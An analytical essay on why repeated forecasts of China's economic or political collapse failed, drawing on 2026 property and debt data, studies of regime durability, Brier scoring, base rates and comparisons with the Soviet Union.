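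Xu Qiyuan, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is more optimistic, arguing in China Banking News' *Why China's deleveraging strategy is struggling* that the assets of state-owned firms make up for heavy local debts. These assets are vast, and Pettis thinks selling some of them would be the most efficient way to pay for the clean-up. But they help only if the government is willing to sell some or take larger dividends, and a sale would weaken the control that has prevented a panic so far.

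If Pettis and Rogoff are right, the likely result is a long slowdown, and possibly stagnation, rather than collapse.

### Property and debt in 2026

The property slump is in its sixth year. Property investment fell 20.6% in the first three quarters of 2026, and new-home sales fell 13.2% by floor area, according to 中国网. Second-hand home sales rose 10.7%, mostly because owners cut their prices. In November, average resale prices in 100 cities were 6.4% lower than a year earlier, and prices fell during the month in every city except Shanghai, according to 愛傳媒's *大陸房市冷熱兩樣情！百城二手房價99城下跌 僅上海逆勢漲 房貸貼息難止跌* (2026).

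New-home prices have been steadier. In October they were 0.1% lower than a year earlier in the four largest cities, 2% lower in the next 31 and 3.6% lower in 35 smaller ones, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026), which also reported that the stock of unsold new homes had fallen for eight months. *前11月中国百城新房价格累计小涨 二手房价下跌* (庞, 2026) reports a private survey in which new-home prices rose by 1.49% between January and November, but that average depends on which homes developers sold, and they have been selling more expensive flats in Beijing and Shanghai.

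Housing investment is also a smaller share of the economy now, so further declines would do less direct damage. It fell from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, the IMF reports. A further 20% drop would directly take about 1.2% off GDP, compared with 2.5% at the 2020 level. However, Rogoff and Yang judge that the sector is only midway through its correction, according to Brookings' *A Tale of Two Countries* (2026).

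Debt has changed hands during the slump. The NIFD's figures for September, which leave out the financial sector, show which parts are still growing.

| Borrower | Debt (% of GDP) | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 56.4 | −2.0% |
| Companies | 178.6 | 7.6% |
| Government | 73.0 | 13.6% |
| Total | 307.9 | 7.0% |

China's ratio of total debt to GDP fell in the second quarter from 309.3% in March, its first quarterly drop since 2022, according to 杜 (2026), in *宏观杠杆率2022年以来首次单季下降，居民部门持续去杠杆*. The NIFD attributes the drop to more expensive imports, which raised nominal growth to 6.0% in the third quarter, and to families and firms borrowing less, so it is probably not a sign of recovery. Households are paying off mortgages early and saving more, which makes each family more financially secure but reduces the income of shops and employers.

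The government has paid one percentage point of the interest on some first-time buyers' mortgages since 1 October. Household loans still shrank by 430 billion yuan in October, Yicai reported. One month is too short to judge the subsidy, but it covers only cheaper homes and lasts at most five years.

### The party's hold on power

China's financial stability depends partly on its politics, because the state needs officials who obey when it orders banks to lend. Scholars who expect the Communist Party to last point to its control over dissent, its ability to adapt and its popularity.

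The government responded to the protests of November 2022 by both suppressing them and changing its policy. Crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and a few people called for Xi to resign. Police filled the streets, checked phones and detained protesters, and within two weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. Protesters got much of what they wanted but had no organisation to press for more.

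In *Authoritarian Resilience*, Andrew Nathan (2003) attributed the party's survival after 1989 to its institutions. Leaders had begun to retire on schedule, officials won promotion partly on merit, and citizens had some ways to complain. Xi has since weakened the retirement norm by removing the presidential term limit and staying for a third term. Barbara Geddes (1999) found that single-party regimes lasted about 23 years on average and regimes built around one person about 15, so a move towards personal rule is a reason to expect the regime to be less durable. The party had already ruled several times longer than either average.

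Support for the central government is very high in surveys. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jessie Turiel, 2020) draws on eight rounds of interviews with more than 31,000 people in all. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% in 2003 to 93% in 2016, while satisfaction with township governments rose from 44% to 70%. People who were afraid to criticise officials would probably have praised the local ones too, so the lower township ratings suggest that many answers were honest. But people may have felt less free to criticise Beijing.

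Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used a list experiment to measure support for the party without asking anyone to reveal a personal view. One group saw a few harmless statements and said only how many they agreed with. A second group saw the same list plus a statement supporting the party. If, for example, the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, then about 60% supported the party. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents expressed support. The list method gave between 50% and 70%, and the true share may be lower because some people distrust any survey. Even so, a government that half its people support is not close to falling.

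Support may also have weakened since 2016. Michael Alisky, Scott Rozelle and Martin Whyte found that about six in ten Chinese people agreed in surveys between 2004 and 2014 that effort is always rewarded in their country, but fewer than three in ten agreed in 2023. More people also blamed poverty on unfair opportunities rather than a lack of ability or effort. These are opinions about the economy, but a party that claims credit for prosperity has reason to worry about them.

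Political forecasts are especially unreliable when people hide their opinions. Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone because people had concealed their dislike of the regime, even from one another. Once a few protested safely, others discovered that they were not alone. The Soviet party lost power in 1991 after ruling for 74 years, so the Chinese party's 77 years in power do not guarantee its survival.

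In 1991, by contrast, the Soviet leadership split, and soldiers would not fire on crowds for the men who tried to seize control. In China, such a split would most likely be over the succession. Xi turned 73 in 2026 and has no obvious heir, and in January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, under investigation.

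## What the failed forecasts do and do not prove

A fight over the succession could still end the party's rule, and 25 years of failed forecasts do not rule that out. How much the failures prove depends on how large a risk the forecasters claimed. Chang wrote as if the government was almost certain to fall by 2011, and its survival refutes that. Its survival is still consistent with a forecast made in 2001 that put the risk at 1% a year.

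### What makes a forecast checkable

Anyone can check a forecast that names an event, a threshold for deciding whether it has happened, a date and a probability. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, wrote questions that specified the first three for forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and contestants supplied the probability. One question, listed in *Compromising improves forecasting*, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. He did, so a contestant who said 90% did better than one who said 60%. A similar forecast about China would be a 5% chance that Laeven and Valencia will record a systemic banking crisis there beginning before 2031.

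Most forecasts of collapse lack at least one of these parts. Chang gave an event and a date but no probability, Shambaugh gave no date, and Krugman did not say how bad a downturn had to be to count as a crash. Long-range forecasters often leave out the same things on other subjects. *How feasible is long range forecasting* describes a review of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Many were too imprecise to judge, and few stated how confident the forecaster was.

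Open Philanthropy, the American funder behind that review, adds that the data needed to check a forecast may become unreliable or disappear. For example, a 2022 forecast that Chinese youth unemployment would pass 25% by the end of 2023 could not be checked against the old series, because the NBS abandoned it in mid-2023.

When Chang replaced 2011 with 2012, he made a new forecast, and both should count as misses. Readers who see only the latest date don't count the earlier miss. Changing a forecast before it fails is different, and good forecasters do it often. Krikke points out in Asia Times that Roubini dropped his hard landing in 2015 and predicted a "bumpy landing" instead, while Zeihan kept his conclusion and shifted the timeline. The tournaments let contestants revise their probabilities as often as they liked, but the scoring covered every day a question stayed open, so early mistakes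 still counted after a late revision.

### Scoring a confident forecast and a modest one

The tournaments ranked contestants by the Brier score, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version is

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. (The tournaments added the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number.) Chang's wording of 2001 left little room for doubt, so 95% is a fair translation of it. The party was still in power at the end of 2011, so the forecast scores

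(0.95 − 0)² = 0.90

A forecaster who gave the same event a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.

| Forecast of collapse by 2011 | Score if there is no collapse | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The 95% forecast was a reasonable gamble only if the true probability of collapse was above 52.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. Above that point, its expected score is better than that of the 10% forecast.

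The outcome of one question cannot show that a forecaster who gave collapse a low probability was right. Forecasts of 10% and 1% both get nearly perfect scores when nothing happens, although the first implies ten times the risk. Someone who always answers 0% would have a perfect score on China for every year so far, but would have got the worst possible score on the Soviet Union in 1991. Scores become informative only over many questions, including some where the unlikely event happened.

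### Twenty-five years without a collapse

The length of time without a collapse does give some information about the yearly risk. If that risk is a constant *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without a collapse is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 25 years from 2001 and then shows what the same risk would mean for the next ten.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of none in 25 years | Chance of one in the next 10 |
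|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 89% |
| 5% | 28% | 40% |
| 1% | 78% | 10% |

Any annual risk of collapse above about 11%, let alone 20%, is hard to reconcile with what happened, because it would have left less than a 5% chance of China going this long without a collapse. Forecasters who have said every few years that collapse is imminent were therefore wrong about the level of risk, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But a risk of 5% a year is still possible, and it would make a collapse by 2036 almost as likely as not.

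Suppose someone in 2001 thought that 20%, 5% and 1% were equally likely to be the true yearly risk of collapse, an average of 8.7%. After 25 years without a collapse, the 20% figure would deserve almost no weight, the 5% figure 26% and the 1% figure 73%. The average would fall to 2.1%, but it could not fall to zero.

The number of failed forecasts adds little to this calculation. Chang, Roubini, Shambaugh and Bass were all wrong about the same country over the same years, so their misses are closer to one test than to four. Until a rare event happens, everyone who predicts it errs in the same direction, so Krikke reads too much into the errors all leaning one way when he argues that mistakes caused by bad data would scatter and that a consistent lean is more informative about the observer. Better evidence of bias is that forecasters kept giving high probabilities and near dates after early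 forecasts had failed.

### How often such events happen elsewhere

Base rates from past booms help to judge which of the risks that China's own record allows are more likely. Of the 28 booms that Pritchett and Summers listed, 21 had ended by 2010, and in 19 of those, growth then slowed by more than 2 percentage points. In six of the 19, or about a third, growth then averaged less than 1.5% a year, the yardstick for stagnation, and in three of those six, income per head fell. Even on low estimates, China's growth since 2010 has been well above the level that usually followed a boom, so its risk of stagnation may be less than a third.

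Laeven and Valencia count 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. If their database covers about 170 countries, that is one crisis for every 58 country-years, or a 1.7% chance per country each year. A country with that average risk had a 65% chance of avoiding a crisis from 2001 to 2025. Even a country with no special defences would therefore probably have avoided one for that long, as China did.

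Banking crises came in waves rather than at a steady average rate, with clusters in Latin America in the early 1980s, in Asia in 1997 and across the rich world in 2008. Only two began between 2020 and 2025, both borderline cases. Banking crises were also usually much milder than an output collapse. In low- and middle-income countries, the median loss over four years added up to 10.8% of one year's GDP, which means output averaged a little under 3% below trend.

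What the failed forecasts prove about the regime's durability depends heavily on which regimes China is compared with. Geddes and colleagues found that autocratic regimes lasted about 14 years on average, which implies that roughly 7% fell each year. The rate was about 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, examined regimes that, like China's, came to power through a violent revolution from below and then remade society. They found 20 such regimes since 1900, and 71% of them lasted at least 30 years, against 19% of other autocracies.

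Going by the dates in the list, the 20 regimes had ruled for a total of 766 years by 2022, and 11 had ended, a rate of 1.4% a year.

| Event | How often | Yearly rate | Chance of none in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis | 164 in about 9,500 country-years | 1.7% | 65% |
| Fall of any autocratic regime | About once in 14 years | 7% | 16% |
| Fall of a revolutionary regime | 11 in 766 years of rule | 1.4% | 70% |

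Scholars who already know that China, Cuba and Vietnam have lasted could easily define a category to fit them. Levitsky and Way guarded against this by defining revolutionary governments by how they took power. They also searched 219 short-lived governments for revolutionary ones and found two, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919. Revolutionary governments still lasted longer than others after Levitsky and Way allowed for income, growth, oil wealth and the type of regime.

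Old revolutionary regimes may face a higher risk of falling than 1.4% a year. After their fortieth year in power, four fell in 212 combined years of rule, or 1.9% a year. Only four of the 20 regimes have lasted 70 years. The Soviet regime fell at 74 and Mexico's at 85, while China's was 77 and Vietnam's 72 in 2026. Two cases are too few to establish an age limit, but no regime in the group has lasted more than 85 years.

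### How much a bad indicator should raise the risk

Bayes' rule shows how to change a base rate when a new piece of evidence arrives. Imagine 1,000 years of rule by regimes like China's, with a 1.4% yearly risk. The regime falls in 14 of those years. Suppose that youth unemployment had jumped before 40% of the falls, which is 5.6 cases, and that it also jumped in 20% of the 986 quiet years, which is 197.2 cases. Then the risk in a year with a jump is

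5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 197.2) = 2.8%

The jump doubles the risk, but the regime still has a 97% chance of surviving the year. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published the counts for youth unemployment. The table keeps the 40% fixed and changes only how common jumps are when nothing goes wrong.

| Quiet years with a jump in youth unemployment | Yearly risk after a jump |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% |
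| 10% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 1.4% |

If jumps are as common in quiet years as before a collapse, they don't help predict one. For a jump to raise the chance of collapse within a year to 50%, jumps would have to be about 70 times as common before a collapse as at other times.

Research supports a modest increase in the estimated risk of collapse when youth unemployment jumps. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), Geddes found strong evidence that regime changes of all kinds are more likely during economic downturns. But Levitsky and Way report that most revolutionary regimes went through severe economic crises, the kind usually associated with the breakdown of autocracies, and that most of them survived. High youth unemployment is also common in countries whose governments have not fallen, such as Spain and South Africa. A jump in youth unemployment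 therefore justifies, at most, roughly doubling the estimated risk.

A falling population should raise the yearly risk by even less. The UN counted 63 countries and areas whose populations had already peaked by 2024, among them Japan and Germany, and few of them have had anything like a collapse. In several former communist countries the population shrank because the old regime had fallen and people could leave, so even in the cases that seem to fit, the collapse may have caused the decline. China's population is also expected to fall every year for the rest of the century, so the decline can't be used to predict the year of a collapse.

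Doubtful GDP figures are a weak sign that a regime is about to fall, for the same reason. Autocracies overstate growth on average, according to Martínez's study of night lights, so exaggeration does little to distinguish the autocracies about to fall from the rest.

Forecasters often list several bad indicators and treat each as separate evidence. If a jump in unemployment doubles the risk of collapse and weak consumer spending doubles it again, together they quadruple it only if they are independent. In China both come partly from the property slump, so treating them as independent counts the slump twice.

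Property and credit are much better warning signs of a banking crisis than youth unemployment. China had a long credit boom followed by falling house prices, which is a common path to such a crisis. That is a good reason to put its risk above the 1.7% average, although the state's control of the banks is a reason to put it lower.

### Why the forecasters erred

Experts' forecasts are poor on most political questions, so bad forecasts about China need no special explanation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting experts' predictions for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 82,361 of them from 284 people, according to Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*. Many questions had three possible answers, such as more, less or about the same. The experts barely did better than someone who gave each answer a 33% chance, according to Jason Collins's summary of the book.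 They beat Berkeley undergraduates, but neither years of experience nor working on their own subject made them more accurate.

The experts' style of thinking did matter. Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs and those who drew on many smaller ones foxes. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs predicted too much change, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, and collapse is about the largest change anyone can predict. Chang based his forecast on the belief that the party could not reform, and Zeihan relies heavily on demography. Both fit the description of a hedgehog, though neither is known to have been among Tetlock's subjects.

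Of the forecasters' errors, confusing fragility with timing has the clearest evidence. Chanos saw the weakness in property 11 years before the bust. Chang was right that the banks were insolvent, but recognizing insolvency is a different skill from predicting when depositors will run. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that experts are good at asking questions and imagining possible futures but not at forecasting.

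Expertise helps with some long-range questions. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Zeihan's forecast that China will break up is a forecast about borders.

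Some forecasts also **left out the state's response**. Chang's scenario needed the police, the banks and the budget to fail together, and comparisons of Evergrande with Lehman Brothers assumed that creditors were free to withdraw. Governments almost everywhere intervene once banks are in trouble, so forecasters should have expected a rescue. In Laeven and Valencia's data, central bank support typically peaked at 20% of the banks' deposits and foreign liabilities. It reached 62% in China's 1998 crisis, partly because the central bank was already financing much of the state banks' lending.

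Forecasters may also have **used the Soviet Union as their only comparison**, but this is harder to prove because they rarely explain how they chose their cases. The columnist Alex Lo, in *Why ‘China doomers’ are almost always wrong*, suspects that Chang's audience hopes for a repeat of the Soviet collapse, but he offers no evidence about their motives. A forecast based only on the Soviet Union would imply that every revolutionary regime falls, when just over half of all 20 such regimes had fallen in more than a century. Geddes and colleagues raised the same objection when another scholar proposed using the communist collapses of 1989–91 to predict the outcome of the Arab Spring.

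Rewards for bold claims probably kept people forecasting collapse. Begley reports that fame was the best single predictor of a pundit's accuracy, and that the most famous pundits were the least accurate. This correlation doesn't show whether the media choose overconfident people or make them overconfident. Hoo (2016), in *Bearish Predictions Come Out of Vested Interests*, mentions attention and the profits of short-sellers, investors who gain when prices fall, but considers flawed assumptions the more fundamental cause. Short-selling may even improve forecasts, since a commentator can be wrong for 20 years and still be invited back, while Bass stood to lose money when the yuan held up.

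The tournaments suggest that people can learn to forecast better. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best volunteer forecasters in the project, which Tetlock helped to lead, were open-minded, knew a lot about politics and revised their estimates often. It also reports that they benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. But most tournament questions closed within about a year, so the results better support asking each year whether China will have a banking crisis by the following December than estimating what China will be like in 2040.

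### The collapse that few people foresaw

Experts on the Soviet Union made the opposite mistake. George Anderson, a former Canadian official, writes in a review of Levitsky and Way's book that most thought the regime was old and corrupt, but few expected it to disappear. In 1983 the Princeton professor Stephen Cohen called the Soviet system remarkably stable. Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, wrote in 1991 that he had never heard the agency suggest that many Soviet citizens saw a growing problem with the whole economy.

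Some of the people who foresaw the Soviet collapse looked much like today's forecasters of Chinese collapse. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in 1970 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and expected a war with China to destroy it. He was seven years early and wrong about the cause. In 1976 the French scholar Emmanuel Todd predicted the collapse from social statistics, above all a rise in infant deaths, and the Soviet government had by then stopped publishing the figures. Part of the rise later turned out to reflect better registration of births and deaths in Central Asia, but the Soviet Union collapsed 15 years after his prediction.

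Tetlock acknowledged in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs are over-represented among people who made the most far-sighted predictions, although they are less accurate on average. A government planning for disasters may reasonably listen to people who are usually wrong, provided it treats their predictions as possibilities to prepare for and not as likely outcomes.

Repeated false alarms about a Soviet collapse also made it easier to ignore the true one. In 1967 the Yale professor Frederick Barghoorn dismissed a French book on the death throes of the Soviet regime as one more in a long line of such predictions. At the base rate for revolutionary regimes, the Soviet regime had about a 29% chance of falling within the next 24 years. Barghoorn was right to think a collapse unlikely, but the earlier failed predictions were no reason to think it impossible.

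Forecasts of collapse can also fail because people act on the warning. Chinese officials knew that the state banks were insolvent in 1998 and that developers owed too much in 2020, and they acted on both problems. If outside criticism helped persuade them, some forecasts failed partly because they prompted officials to act. We can't measure how often this happened, and it does not excuse forecasters who said that nothing could be done.

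### What China shares with the Soviet Union

The Soviet regime survived far worse shocks than the one that ended it. Levitsky and Way recount that when Germany invaded in June 1941, whole divisions disintegrated and Stalin withdrew to his country house. American military planners expected the country to be conquered within three months. The regime lasted another 50 years, then fell in peacetime. The worst economic damage came afterwards, when Russia's output shrank by about 40% in the 1990s. Economic strain contributed to the regime's fall, but the collapse in output was more a result of that fall than a cause of it.

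Levitsky and Way trace the durability of revolutionary regimes to a united leadership, loyal security forces and the destruction of rival organisations. The last condition still holds in China. The unity of the leadership and the loyalty of the security forces are harder to judge from outside, since nobody who fought in the revolution is still in charge and Xi has purged senior generals. Like the Soviet Union, China has officials who have inflated statistics, citizens who may hide what they think, and a ruling party that controls the army.

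Other differences make a Soviet-style ending less likely.

| | Soviet Union in the late 1980s | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ethnic group | Russians, 51% of the population | Han Chinese, 91% |
| Regions | 15 republics with a formal right to secede | No right to secede |
| Economy | Shortages and little growth | Unsold goods and slowing growth |
| Foreign finances | Growing debts, reliance on oil exports | Trade surplus and net foreign assets |
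| Political control | Looser censorship, contested elections | Tighter censorship, no national elections |

The ethnic and constitutional differences between China and the Soviet Union matter most for forecasts that China will break up, because the Soviet republics already had their own governments and borders when the centre weakened. The economic differences make a payments crisis less likely. Neither set of differences makes a split among the party's leaders less likely.

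Chinese leaders have studied the Soviet case. Xi told officials in 2012 that the Soviet party had lost its convictions and that nobody had been man enough to resist its end. That makes him unlikely to copy Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms were meant to strengthen the system but, as Anderson puts it, knocked the props out from under the party. But the Soviet leadership itself chose Gorbachev in 1985 through its usual secretive process, and outsiders could not have predicted what he would do from any statistic published before then. China's next leader will probably emerge through a similar process.
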